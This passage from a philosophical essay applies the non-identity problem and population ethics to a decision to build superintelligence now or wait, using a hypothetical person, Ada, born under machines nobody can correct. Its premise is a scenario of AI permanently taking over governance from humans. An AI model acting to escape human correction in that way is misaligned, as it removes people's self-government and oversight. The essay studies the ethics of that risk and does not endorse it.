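Ada could also be glad to be alive without being glad that machines govern her. People born under dictatorships often enjoy their lives and still want the dictator gone. Parfit could reply that Ada waives only her complaint about the original decision, and that she can still complain about how the machines treat her now. This is consistent, but complaining about her treatment is of little use to her if nobody can correct the machines.

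Parfit concedes that an appeal to rights may provide some objection, because we cannot assume that everyone would waive their rights. It would be surprising if everyone in a population of 10 billion waived them, and one person's waiver does not cancel anyone else's right.

### A right that nobody could have fulfilled

The man who wrote to *The Times* could not have been born to a mature mother, so it seems odd to accuse his mother of violating a right that she could not have fulfilled. Woodward replies that it can be wrong to create someone whose rights you know you cannot fulfil, just as it is wrong to make a promise you know you cannot keep. Magnusson imagines a man who promises to help paint a friend's house, although he knows that his heart condition prevents him from doing physical work. He is to blame for making the promise even though he is not to blame for his condition.

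This explains how someone can be at fault for taking on an impossible duty, but it may not explain a complaint as serious as Ada's. A false promise usually leaves people worse off because they rely on it. Without the promise, the friend might have found another helper, whereas Ada gave up no alternative because of what the government did.

Magnusson also considers a surgeon who finds an unconscious man trapped under a car and amputates his arm to save his life. The man has no legitimate complaint, since he would otherwise have died. But he would have one if the surgeon had crashed into him on purpose to operate. Magnusson argues that parents who knowingly conceive a child in terrible conditions are more like the second surgeon, because they created the situation in which the child has no better option. One could answer that the crash made the man worse off, whereas conceiving a child does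 not make the child worse off. The analogy still shows that the lack of a better option is a weak excuse for someone who determined what the options were.

The objection also applies less well to Ada than to a child with an incurable genetic disorder. The machines' design, not her genes, prevents her from governing herself, and the companies are responsible for that design. If someone restored human control during her lifetime, her right would be fulfilled, just as digging up the nuclear waste in time would have saved the people it killed.

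### The enslaved couple

If being born into a world without self-government violates Ada's rights, her parents might seem to have wronged her by having her. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this problem with a couple who are slaves, cannot escape, and know that any child they have will also be a slave. The child surely has the same right to freedom as Harry, but it seems harsh to say that the couple act wrongly by having one.

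Magnusson accepts a conclusion of this kind for parents who cannot meet a child's basic needs. He compares them to people who cannot raise a child adequately because of their own traumatic childhoods. Such people are less to blame, and others may have a duty to help them, but their child still has a right to a decent upbringing. The philosopher David DeGrazia, by contrast, would excuse parents whose circumstances are beyond their control.

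A better answer is to ask who takes away the child's freedom. The enslaved couple give their child life, but the slave-owner makes the child a slave. Harry's parents are different because they arranged his slavery themselves. In the running example, the government and the companies put the machines in charge, while Ada's parents only had a child under conditions they didn't create. Ada can therefore complain about the government without condemning her parents.

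Rights can also conflict. The philosopher Ingmar Persson doubts that a theory can consistently give a child the right not to be born with a condition such as hereditary deafness and also give the parents the right to have that child. Existing people might similarly claim a right to seek cures that only superintelligence could provide, and companies might claim a right to do research. But the freedom to seek a cure need not include the freedom to put everyone under permanent rule by machines, just as the freedom to have children does not include the freedom to sell them. Where a conflict remains, someone who believes in rights can avoid the inconsistency by saying that one right outweighs another, but the outweighed right might be Ada's.

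### Exploitation

The philosopher Hallie Liberto tries to avoid both the problem of waiver and that of the enslaved couple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she focuses on whether future people are treated unfairly compared with existing people, and so wrongfully exploited. Harry's parents, who gain $50,000 from his slavery, would have exploited him even if he were glad to be alive, just as the factory owner exploits workers who are glad to have a job. The enslaved couple do not exploit their child, so Liberto's account does not imply that they act wrongly.

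How well the charge of exploitation fits superintelligence depends on who gains and who loses. The charge is strong if existing people gain extra centuries of life and keep control of the machines for as long as they want it, and the machines become uncorrectable only afterwards. It is weaker in the comfortable outcome of the running example, because existing people lose self-government too and Ada gets the same medicine as they do.

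The Encyclopedia also gives reasons to doubt that exploitation can explain every case. A choice like Depletion may still seem wrong even if existing people gain nothing from it, or if new technology leaves future people much better off than existing people. A government that rushed to build superintelligence out of carelessness, with no benefit to anyone alive, would exploit nobody, but it would hardly have acted better than one that did so for profit.

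### The Maastricht Principles

Some human rights experts argue that future generations already have legal rights. Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023), in *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, point out that no human rights instrument limits rights to people alive today. The Principles are an expert opinion, not a treaty, so they do not bind governments by themselves. More than 75 human rights organisations, experts and scientists have endorsed them, according to Maastricht University. The drafters say they aim to interpret and develop existing law as well as clarify it, so not every principle is settled law. The German judges in *Neubauer*, for example, did not recognise any rights of future generations.

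Several of the Principles would count against Build Now. They list self-determination among the rights of future generations and treat developing AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of those rights as a violation. Governments must avoid creating a substantial risk of such violations if they can reasonably foresee it, and must prohibit dangerous research where appropriate. Businesses must respect the same rights. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to go ahead, and it grows with the scale and irreversibility of the threat. A company that wanted to build superintelligence would therefore have to show that it was safe enough.

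Liebenberg and colleagues also want future generations to have representatives, such as ombudspersons or members of parliament with reserved seats. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* adds that these representatives should have legal standing in national and international courts.

It is harder to say what a court could award Ada. The Principles entitle victims to full reparation, which can include restoration, compensation or a public apology, according to PILA's *Signatories adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023). Compensating her would face the same obstacle as in wrongful-life suits, but apologizing to her or giving her a vote would not.

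The Principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist but will exist, and the definition includes peoples as well as individuals. A complaint might therefore come from a nation. A nation can survive while all its members change, so the same nation might exist under Build Now and under Wait. If it would lose its self-government under Build Now but keep it under Wait, then Build Now makes it worse off, even on the comparative account. Philosophers disagree about whether a nation can have a moral complaint beyond those of its members. If it can, Ada could make that complaint only on the nation's behalf.

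## Testing a complaint made for whoever will be born

A phrase such as "her first child" or "those who live in 2100", like the name of a nation, can refer to different people depending on what we choose. Some philosophers use such phrases to defend later people's complaints. On their view, Ada can object to Build Now because Wait would have been better for whoever took her place, even though that person would not have been Ada.

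### The fourteen-year-old girl

Parfit introduces the non-identity problem with a fourteen-year-old girl who wants to have a baby now. If she waited several years, she would have a different child and could give that child a better start. We tell her that waiting would be better for her, and she answers that this is her own affair. So we tell her that waiting would be better for her child.

In one sense this is true. Before she conceives, "her child" can mean whichever child she has, just as "the winner" can mean whoever wins a race that hasn't started. But once she has had a son, "her child" naturally means him. Waiting would not have been better for him, because he would never have existed.

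Parfit accepts that the sentence has a true reading but denies that this explains what is wrong with the girl's choice. He compares her to a general who always makes his side the winning side, which shows military skill if he wins battles but not if he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, the girl could make things better for "her child" by improving a particular child's life or by having a different child. The familiar moral principle is that we should not make things worse for a particular person, and the girl has not done that. Anyone who condemns her choice on the basis of the true reading must defend a new principle.

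Campaigners' claims about superintelligence have the same two readings. "Our great-grandchildren will be worse off if we rush" can be true of whoever our great-grandchildren turn out to be, but not of any particular one of them. In an early paper, Parfit asked whether we should pretend that policies like Depletion are against future people's interests. Hoffmann (2020) recalls in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* that Parfit was tempted to suppress his own argument, in case people concluded that they could worry less about the remote effects of policies. On the first reading, campaigners don't have to pretend, but they still have to answer Parfit's objection that this reading explains nothing.

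### Better for whoever fits the description

The philosopher Caspar Hare tries to answer it by using two Latin terms to separate the readings. An outcome is *de re* better for someone if it is better for that very individual. It is *de dicto* better for, say, the girl's child if whoever is her child in that outcome is better off than whoever would otherwise have been her child.

Build Now is de dicto worse for the people who live in 2100. Some of them are already alive and can make the ordinary complaint. If humanity survives, the average level of the others is 66 under Build Now and about 77 under Wait.

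Hare argues that we already care about this kind of betterness. In his example, Tess, a state safety officer, introduces tough seat belt rules, and a year later car accident injuries are less severe. A critic points out that accidents depend on split-second timing. Drivers spent a few seconds fumbling with their belts, and without that delay most of last year's victims would not have crashed, so Tess made things worse for those particular people. Hare thinks she has obviously done her job anyway, because her job was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

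Boonin objects that Tess's job can be described in two ways. She might have to ensure that whoever crashes suffers less injury, or that whoever crashes ends up healthier. On the second description, she could succeed by diverting accidents towards fitter people, which is absurd. But only the second description fits choices about whom to create. Boonin also describes a new doctor with twice as many applicants as she can accept. If she had to do what was best for the health of "my patients", whoever they were, she would have to take the healthiest applicants.

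This objection is stronger against parents who select an embryo for its genes than against Build Now. The people who would flourish under Wait would live better than Ada because the government had given them better conditions, not because they were hardier. Anyone born in Ada's place under Build Now would have lived under the same machines. Choosing Wait is therefore more like making crashes less severe than choosing fitter victims. But Tess's victims were well before they crashed, so each of them lost something, whereas Ada was never in a better condition. Hare's case supports a duty to whoever will live in 2100, but it does not show that Ada has suffered a loss.

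Hare also thinks such a duty can explain why the resulting child has a special grievance. In his example, Mary conceives Mariette, who is in poor health, when she could have waited and had a healthy child instead. If Mary had merely made the world worse, everyone could object equally. But Mary owed concern to her child, and only Mariette is that child. Martin (2024) points out in *Navigating Nonidentity* that Hare still does not assume that Mary wronged Mariette herself.

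Ada could similarly tell the government that it owed concern to its future citizens and that she is one of them. She would find it harder to make this complaint to a foreign company, because its relationship to people living in 2100 is much less like a mother's to her child.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Jeffrey Reiman reaches a similar result with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own identity, talents or place in society. Reiman applies the veil to choices about future people, so the people choosing also don't know who will exist.

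Someone behind this veil does not know who she is, so she cannot favour Build Now on the ground that it would create her in particular. If she knows only that she will be a later person, she would choose Wait whatever her attitude to risk, because Wait gives her a much smaller chance of living without self-government and no chance of misery.

The result depends on who is behind the veil. If everyone there is certain to be born, the method leaves out that later people owe their existence to the choice, which is what causes the problem. If the group also includes people who may never be born, they have to compare living with never existing, which Heyd thinks is impossible. The veil may still be a good way to find a fair policy. But a person harmed by an unfair law can usually say that a fair one would have treated her better, and Ada cannot say this about Wait.

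### A looser idea of identity

In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, Wolf (2009) challenges the claim that a different person would have lived in Ada's place. He argues that "identity" has several senses and that the right one depends on our purpose. If a will leaves money to John and Mitzi's fourth child, that child inherits whether the couple conceive in March or in May, because it is the same child for the purposes of the will.

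Wolf also questions how much genes matter to identity. He argues that if a therapy changed the DNA in all of a patient's cells but left him otherwise the same, he would still be the same person and would still owe the hospital for the treatment. Wolf then imagines that your parents had a child on your birthday who looked and acted exactly like you but had slightly different genes. He sees no reason to insist that this child would have been someone else.

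Wolf wants to identify future people, for moral purposes, by their place rather than their origin. He builds on Douglas MacLean's *place-holder criterion*, under which we wrong a person if they are worse off than whoever would have fitted the same description if we had acted differently. By this criterion we wronged Ada, because she is worse off than whoever would have had her place under Wait.

Parfit had already rejected a view like this as absurd. He was the second of three children, and if his mother had not conceived him, her second child would have been his younger sister. The view seems to imply that he would then have been his sister. Wolf replies that he does not have to accept this in every sense of "identity". He claims only that being the second child is sometimes what matters, for example if a will named "the second child" as a beneficiary.

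This is a fair reply about wills, but a will only has to settle who gets the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether your father's first child could have been you even if your father had never met your mother and the child was very different and born at another time. We can devise a theory on which the answer is yes, but it is unclear why we should accept it.

Wolf adopts his sense of identity mainly because it makes the identities of future people morally irrelevant, as he thinks they should be. Parfit also thinks they are morally irrelevant, but he explains this without saying that Ada would have existed under Wait. Wolf's argument therefore gives little independent support to the claim that she has a complaint.

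### What no one could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of right and wrong, *contractualism*, may need no special account of identity. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burdens it places on them with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others.

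In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Katz illustrates the method with a drunk driver, Abraham, who swerves along a quiet road at night and passes another driver, Bill, without hitting him. Banning drunk driving would inconvenience people in Abraham's position. Permitting it would put anyone else on the road at risk of death. That risk is the greater burden, so a principle that permits drunk driving fails. We can work this out without knowing anything about Bill except that he is on the road.

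Scanlon calls such a general position a *standpoint*. Rahul Kumar argues that standpoints solve the non-identity problem. We can say what an employer owes an employee without knowing who either of them is, and we can say what we owe a future person in the same way. On Kumar's view, Ada's identity is irrelevant to what we owe her, so it is also irrelevant that she would not have existed under Wait. Once she is born, she belongs to the type "future person" and can complain that we denied her the treatment we owed people of that type.

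Scanlon is more cautious. In a passage that Martin quotes, he considers the standpoint of people who live in very bad conditions because of a policy, but who would never have existed without it. He says it is not obvious to him that they have no objection, but he has no worked-out view. Unlike Kumar, he includes the fact that these people would not exist without the policy, so he would still have to explain why this fact does not defeat their objection.

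### A principle for superintelligence

To apply contractualism to Build Now, we need a principle that would permit it. One candidate is:

*A government may let companies build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it under human control, if people alive at the time can expect to benefit.*

People living in 2100 could object that this principle makes them about four times as likely to live without self-government as a stricter one requiring thirty years of safety work first would.

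A defender of Build Now might answer that these people would not exist under the stricter principle. Kumar would say that this is a fact about Ada and her contemporaries as individuals, not about the standpoint of someone living in 2100. The defender also cannot appeal to cures and wealth, because people born under Wait would have them too. Nor do the risks of Wait help the defender, because contractualists compare a principle with the available alternatives, and Wait is much safer.

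The defender's best answer is that existing people could reject the stricter principle, because many of them would die during the thirty years. Kumar's argument shows at most that the government has to consider both their objection and later people's, not that later people's objection outweighs theirs.

### Is the complaint Ada's own?

Even if people in Ada's position could reject the principle, Ada herself might have no reason to. David Wasserman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, says a child might see an unavoidable difficulty as a "perfectly acceptable price to pay" for a life worth living. Ada might see the machines the same way.

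Katz develops this point with a case adapted from Boonin. A doctor tells Wilma that she is at raised risk of conceiving a blind child unless she takes a cheap pill every day for two months. She skips the pills and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. If she had waited, she would have had a sighted son, Rocks, instead. Pebbles wishes she could see, but she loves Mozart and is happy to be alive. Katz argues that Pebbles could reasonably accept Wilma's justification, because the same decision gave her everything she values. Wilma may still have acted wrongly, since a principle that permits such carelessness fails from the standpoint of future children. But it does not follow that she wronged Pebbles.

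Katz supports the distinction by changing the story of the drunk driver. Suppose Bill had thought about going out that night but stayed home. Abraham would still have acted wrongly, but he would not have wronged Bill, who was never at risk. Katz thinks Wilma did not put Pebbles at risk either. She affected the chance that a blind child would come to exist.

A defender of standpoints could say that we can wrong people by taking risks with their lives, even if they end up better off and have no regrets. Martin tests this reply with a choice between two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better, but treatment B is cheaper, and no patient is suitable for both. A patient who can have only B has no reason to object that B was chosen, although patients as a group would do better with A. But a patient who does not yet know which treatment would suit her can object to B, because for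 all anyone knows, she could have had A.

According to Martin, nobody is in this second patient's position in Depletion, because each person could have lived in only one of the two worlds, depleted or conserved. Roberts would disagree, because she thinks Ada had prospects under both options. But the patient already exists and is ill while the doctors decide, so they can owe her a justification based on her prospects. It is harder to see how the government could owe one to each of the countless people who might be born.

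Martin concludes that the reasons behind a complaint must be the person's own. If Ada's description includes the fact that she would not have existed under Wait, she loses her comparative objection. Kumar avoids this by leaving that fact out of her description, but he still has to show that he has a reason for the omission besides reaching the verdict he wants.

### People or outcomes?

These views may also be impersonal, despite sounding as if they were about people. Parfit, quoted by Martin, calls someone like "your future child" a "general person", meaning a vast group of possible people, one of whom will be actual. Saying that a general person is worse off under Build Now seems to mean only that one possible person would be worse off than a different one would have been. That gives us an impersonal reason to prefer Wait.

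Contractualists have particular reason to worry about the non-identity problem, because Scanlon does not allow impersonal objections. If someone wants to turn the Grand Canyon into a theme park, I can object that I could no longer enjoy the view, but not that the canyon is valuable in itself.

Kumar's view still differs from the view that we should produce the greatest total welfare. On most versions of contractualism, we consider each standpoint separately and do not add up small benefits to many people to outweigh a disaster for one. This matters for the 1% chance of misery, which someone who adds up welfare could offset with enough small gains elsewhere. But a rule about how to compare people's objections does not explain why Ada has one. The rule can give a campaigner good grounds to say that Build Now is unjustifiable from the standpoint of future generations, but it does not show that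 Build Now wrongs any particular great-grandchild.

### When the numbers differ

In the running example, the later population is 10 billion unless humanity dies out, so each person under one option can have a counterpart under the other. Suppose instead that Build Now led to 12 billion later people at level 70, and Wait to 10 billion at level 80. MacLean's criterion compares each person with whoever would otherwise have had the same place. Under Wait, 2 billion of the places would be empty, and nothing determines which ones. Wolf admits in a note that different population sizes cause a problem for his view. He thinks there is a natural solution but says he cannot articulate it there.

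One could compare averages instead, but this has strange results. Suppose one option leads to 10 billion people at level 80, and the other to 10 billion at 80 plus a billion at 75. The second option has a lower average, so by this method it is worse for "those who live in 2100". Yet the extra people have excellent lives and everyone else is as well off as under the first option, so it is hard to see what any of them could complain about.

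Kumar asks what a principle would mean for anyone in a given position, so he does not need to match people one to one. But a person who is certain to exist and is choosing only for herself has no reason to care how many others exist. She would prefer a world of a thousand people at level 81 to one of 10 billion at level 80. The same is true behind Reiman's veil if everyone there is sure to be born. Parfit thinks choices that affect how many people exist raise the hardest questions, including whether it is better in itself for more people to live.

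Wolf borrows an example from David Velleman in which a castaway puts a note in a bottle promising a reward to "you", meaning whoever finds it. If nobody finds the bottle, "you" refers to nobody. Likewise, in the extreme case where Build Now kills everyone, "those who live in 2100" refers to nobody, so there is no one for whom the decision could be de dicto worse.

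## Objecting on impersonal grounds: a future that is worse but worse for no one

Parfit answers the non-identity problem by rejecting the person-affecting restriction, so he can object to Build Now even if it is worse for no one. His objection is that it may leave later people at level 40 when different people could have lived at 80. This reason is *impersonal* because it does not depend on what the decision did to Ada.

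### Two medical programmes

Parfit tests this idea with two rare conditions, J and K, which cause the same disability in a woman's child. If a pregnant woman has J, a simple treatment protects the child. K has no treatment, but it always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it can avoid having a child with the disability by waiting to conceive. There is money for only one of two programmes. Pregnancy Testing would find and treat women with J, and Preconception Testing would find women with K and advise them to wait. Each would prevent 1,000 of the 2,000 cases that occur each year.

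If the planners cancel Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that treatment would have prevented, so the decision is worse for these children. If they cancel Preconception Testing, just as many children will have the disability, but the decision is not worse for them. Their lives are worth living, and they would not have existed under the programme, because their parents would have waited and conceived different children.

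Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. Either way, 1,000 children a year will have the disability, and the only difference is that one group could have been cured. He stipulates that these children never learn this, since knowing might make the disability harder to bear. They are then no worse off than the children in the other group would have been, and he thinks they have no stronger claim to help. If Preconception Testing prevented a few more cases, he would choose it.

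Someone who accepts the person-affecting restriction can reply that this begs the question. If treatment would have spared a child the disability, the child has lost something, and on their view this loss is why the child has a stronger claim. The case makes Parfit's position attractive but does not prove it. He says that some people he knows disagree with his judgement and more share it.

This is the No-Difference View, which he also takes of Depletion. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, quotes Tim Mulgan's version, on which if we think the same people will exist whatever we choose, and then discover that different people will, this should make no difference to our moral deliberations. Suppose geneticists tell the government that, by coincidence, the same 10 billion later people will exist under Build Now and Wait. Ada would then have an ordinary complaint if she ended up at 40 instead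 of 80. The next day, the geneticists admit they were wrong. On the No-Difference View, the government's reason to wait is just as strong as before, although Ada no longer has a complaint.

Many philosophers take a middle position, which Parfit calls the Two-Tier View. They think the reason still holds after the geneticists' correction but is weaker.

### The same number of people

To explain what is wrong with choices like Depletion, Parfit first proposed the Same Number Quality Claim, or *Q*: if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. In the running example, flourishing, comfort without self-government, and misery each contain 10 billion later people. By *Q*, comfort without self-government is therefore worse than flourishing, and misery is worse than both.

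Q has the awkward implication that if it would have been better if other people had lived at 80 instead, it would have been better if Ada had never existed. Parfit says that he could accept the same implication if he were the child of the fourteen-year-old girl. It does not mean that the child's existence is bad, or that he or his mother ought to regret it all things considered. We already think this way about the First World War. Hardly anyone born today would exist if it had not happened, but we can be glad to be alive and still believe that the world would have gone better without it.

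Jonsson extends this kind of comparison to a future that never ends. In the example, one person lives in each period. Under conservation everyone has a wellbeing level of 2, while under depletion the first two people are at 3 and the rest are at 1. Both totals are infinite, so adding up wellbeing cannot rank the two futures, and no one's level can be compared across them because different people live in each. Jonsson instead compares whoever is born at a given time in one future with whoever is born at that time in the other. Conservation then ranks higher, because everyone born after the second period is better off than their counterpart under depletion.

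Q applies only when the same number of people would exist in each outcome, so it cannot compare extinction with any other outcome. It also does not explain why quality matters, and several theories that imply Q conflict when the numbers differ.

### Total wellbeing

In *Population axiology*, Greaves sets out the main theories of this kind. If *n* is the number of people who ever live and *w* is their average level, the three simplest theories measure the value of an outcome as follows:

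| View | Value of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Total | *n* × *w* |
| Average | *w* |
| Critical-level | *n* × (*w* − *c*), where *c* is a fixed level above 0 |

We can apply the total view to the later people in the running example by multiplying the chance of each outcome by 10 billion people and by their level. Extinction adds nothing. In billions of units, where one unit is one level for one person, the expected totals are:

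- Build Now: (0.01 × 10 × −20) + (0.29 × 10 × 40) + (0.60 × 10 × 80) = −2 + 116 + 480 = 594
- Wait: (0.08 × 10 × 40) + (0.90 × 10 × 80) = 32 + 720 = 752

Wait is better by 158 billion units. About 97 billion of these come from better lives. The other 61 billion come from the lower chance of extinction, and they count only if there is value in lives that would otherwise never be lived.

These calculations are the same as in Roberts's argument about Ada, except that 10 billion people replace her chance of being born. The total view uses them without assuming that Ada herself has a complaint.

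It also gives misery little weight. A 1% chance that 10 billion people live at −20 subtracts only 2 billion units from Build Now. Raising the comfortable outcome from 40 to 41 would add 2.9 billion, more than offsetting this. Someone who considered the complaints of the people in misery would be unlikely to accept that trade so easily.

The best-known objection concerns population size. Ten billion people at level 80 have a total of 800 billion. The total view ranks a world of 801 billion people at level 1 higher because its total is slightly larger, even though every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit gave the name *repugnant conclusion* to the general claim that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers deny that the conclusion is repugnant,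 or argue that almost every credible theory implies some version of it, but most still agree with Parfit that it is repugnant.

### Averages and critical levels

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion because an average welfare of 1 is lower than an average of 80. But it implies that a couple would make the world worse by having a very happy child if everyone else were even happier. It also goes wrong in a case the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Parfit, where everyone's life is hellish, because it implies that adding more people whose lives are slightly less hellish would be an improvement.

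The average view also leads to the *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people with lives worse than nothing can be better than adding people with lives worth living. In a world of 10 billion people at 80, adding 1 billion people in misery, at −20, lowers the average to about 71, while adding 10 billion people at Ada's level of 40 lowers it to 60. On the average view, adding the billion in misery is therefore better.

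On critical-level views, a variant of the total view, an extra life improves the world only if it is above level *c*. If *c* is 20, Build Now is worth 414 billion units and Wait 556 billion. A vast population at level 1 then has a large negative value, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. The critical level resembles the minimum in the threshold view of harm, but a life below it makes the world worse without thereby giving the person who lives it a complaint.

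Greaves says defenders of this view face a dilemma about where to set *c*. If it is low, an enormous population just above it can still outweigh a smaller one with excellent lives, which is close to the conclusion they wanted to avoid. If it is high, they must accept troubling versions of the sadistic conclusion. With *c* at 50, adding 10 billion people at 40 lowers total value by 100 billion units, while adding 1 billion people at −20 lowers it by only 70 billion. The comfortable outcome would also be worse than having no later people, although everyone in it is glad to be alive.

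*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* defends critical-level views on the grounds that the sadistic conclusion may be less serious than it appears. It helps a little that both additions are bad on this view, and one is only worse than the other. Still, it is hard to believe that adding 10 billion comfortable lives is the worse of the two.

Some philosophers have tried to combine the total and average views. On one such theory, extra people add a lot of value when the population is small and very little when it is large. This avoids the repugnant conclusion but not the sadistic one. Sider devised another theory, which he did not propose seriously, that avoids both by giving more weight to the people who are best off. It implies that if Jim's welfare is 100 and Bob's is 20, moving both to 60 would make things worse. According to Greaves, such problems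 are unavoidable. Several *impossibility theorems* prove that no theory can meet all of certain very plausible conditions, so choosing a theory means choosing which intuition to give up.

We can compare Build Now and Wait without settling this. Wait makes flourishing more likely and every other outcome less likely, so any view that ranks flourishing above the other three outcomes favours Wait as far as later people are concerned. The choice of theory affects how strong the reason to wait is, and it could favour Build Now instead if the two options led to populations of different sizes.

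### Being born as a benefit

In his last paper, Parfit said it had been a bad mistake to rely on impersonal principles such as Q. Many people reject such principles because they think this part of morality should be about what is good or bad for people. He now thought he could explain in those terms what is wrong with Depletion.

Following Jeff McMahan, Parfit claims that causing someone to have a life worth living gives them an *existential benefit*, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. The usual objection is that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit replies that most good things are good in themselves. Having friends is better than having none, but that is not the only reason friendship is good.

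The argument is stronger for suffering. Suppose Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be bad for Sam to have this life, and we can say so without imagining a Sam who never exists and is better off. Parfit argues that if starting a wretched life can be bad for the person who lives it, starting a happy life can be good for the person who lives it.

He then proposes the *Wide Principle*, on which an outcome is in one way worse than another if it would benefit people less, even if different people would exist in each. Build Now could be good for Ada and still be worse than Wait, because Wait would probably have benefited whoever lived instead much more than Build Now benefits her.

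When two outcomes contain different numbers of people, "benefits people more" can mean a larger total benefit or a larger benefit for each person. Under Parfit's *Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, each of these makes an outcome better in one way. In the earlier variation, Build Now leads to 12 billion people at 70 and Wait to 10 billion at 80. Build Now has the larger total, 840 billion against 800 billion, but Wait gives each person a larger benefit. The principle includes no rule for weighing these against each other.

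Masny (2019), in *On Parfit’s Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, suggests comparing ratios. The total under Build Now is 1.05 times as large, while each life under Wait is about 1.14 times as good, so Wait is better by this comparison. The total view favors Build Now.

Parfit hoped the principle would avoid the repugnant conclusion. He compared a million people at level 1,000 with 100 billion people at level 1. The second group has 100 times the total, but each life in the first is 1,000 times as good, so he ranked the first higher. Masny answers that the same reasoning favors the second group if it is large enough. With 10 trillion people at level 1, its total is 10,000 times that of the first group, which outweighs the first group's 1,000-fold advantage per life.

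Parfit also suggested that no increase in the total could make up for a great loss in the quality of each life. Masny tests a version of this principle on which a larger total can make up for lives that are up to ten times worse, but no more. Consider three populations of 1,000 people at level 100, a million at level 10 and a billion at level 1. The second is better than the first, because its total is 100 times as large and its lives are only ten times worse. The third is better than the second for the same reason. But the first is better than the third, because the lives in the third are a hundred times worse. Parfit could not accept this circle, since he insisted that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Masny concludes that the principle does imply the repugnant conclusion, though only with far more people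 than the total view requires.

### More than one kind of value

Other philosophers combine different kinds of reason. McMahan considers a couple deciding whether to have a third child, who would be very happy but would be a burden on the two they already have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, on such a view the couple should weigh the third child's happiness against the burden on the other two. For superintelligence, this approach can count both the impersonal reason to wait and the complaints of existing people.

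Larry Temkin thinks the value of an outcome also depends on ideals such as equality, fairness and human flourishing. Someone who agreed could add self-government to these ideals. A world run by machines that nobody can correct would then be worse in one respect, even if everyone in it lived at level 80. This argument would help campaigners who care more about human control than about comfort.

The Encyclopedia objects that pluralists have not said precisely enough how to balance these values, so we cannot check what their theories imply in hard cases. This is a fair criticism of the theories. But people often have to weigh different kinds of reasons without a formula, and a government choosing between Build Now and Wait does not need one to see that lives at 80 are better than lives at 40.

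### Worse, but wrong?

A choice can make things worse without being wrong, and Boonin relies on this distinction. According to Parfit, Boonin accepts that choices like Depletion make things go much worse and denies only that they are wrong. Boonin compares them with failing to give an aid agency a fairly small sum that would save a distant child's life. Most people think giving the money would be better, but they don't think keeping it is wrong.

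Parfit replies that this comparison raises the separate question of how much morality can demand of us. To set that question aside, he considers cases in which the better option would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights, or have any other moral flaw. In such cases, he argues, it would be wrong to choose the option that makes things go much worse. This seems right, since a government would have no excuse for failing to give later people much better lives if it could do so without burdening anyone.

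Wait is not such an option, because many existing people would die during the thirty years. Parfit's reply shows that an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone, but not that Build Now is wrong.

### Does Ada get her complaint back?

One could argue that the Wide Principle restores later people's complaint, because it concerns what is good for people, unlike an objection to spoiling the Grand Canyon that appeals only to the value of the canyon itself. Under Build Now, later people will probably get less than later people could have had, and Ada is one of those who get less. If the No-Difference View is also right, the reason to wait is as strong as an ordinary complaint would have been.

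This argument succeeds for people in misery. Heyd rejected their complaints because he thought we cannot compare a life with never existing. On Parfit's later view, we do not need that comparison, because fifty years of suffering is bad for Sam in itself. If Build Now causes lives like Sam's, the people who live them can correctly object that they have been harmed.

The principle implies, however, that Build Now benefited Ada. Parfit even says that people we cause to have good lives have reasons to be grateful. The people who would have received more under Wait never exist, so they cannot complain either. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a woman called Eve, who would have sixty happy years and no suffering. If we do not press it, nothing can be said against our choice from Eve's point of view, because she never exists to make what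 Pummer calls "ghostly" complaints.

Suppose a charity gives one person $40 when it could have given someone else $80. The first person has nothing to complain about, but the second might. Under Build Now, Ada is in the first person's position, and nobody is in the second's.

The second answer is therefore the better one for Ada. The impersonal reason replaces her complaint rather than restoring it. She can still say that the government chose badly, but her objection has no more authority than a historian's or anyone else's.

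Parfit accepts this result. He admits that the *No Complainants Claim*, which says an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone, has moral force. But he thinks avoiding complaints is only part of morality. We could avoid giving people reasons to complain by doing nothing, but they have reason to be grateful to us only if we do them some good.

### Apology, compensation and representation

If nobody was wronged, it is unclear to whom the government could apologise. Parfit says that the fourteen-year-old girl perhaps ought to feel some moral regret about having her child so early, even if she loves him and does not regret it overall. A government could likewise tell Ada's generation that it had chosen recklessly. But an apology to Ada usually implies that the government wronged her, whereas it would regret that her generation exists instead of a better-off one. If Build Now violated her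 right to self-government, however, the government owes her an apology in the ordinary sense.

Compensation depends even more clearly on someone having a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point about reparations, which seem to require victims. An impersonal reason can still favour helping Ada, because she now exists and her life could go better. But if the AI companies pay their profits into a fund as compensation, Ada's generation has first claim to the money. If the fund's aim is only to make the future go better, the trustees should spend it wherever it improves lives most, which might be on the generation after hers.

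Representation is easier to justify on impersonal grounds, because a person who speaks for later people in parliament does not need a client with a complaint. The trustees of a museum can likewise defend its collection without supposing that the paintings have rights. But a trustee for later people would have a different job from a lawyer for them. The lawyer would try to protect each person from being wronged, and would probably treat the 1% chance of misery as the most urgent issue. A trustee who followed the total view would count that chance as 2 billion units out of several hundred billion, and might support a policy that led to more people with worse lives.

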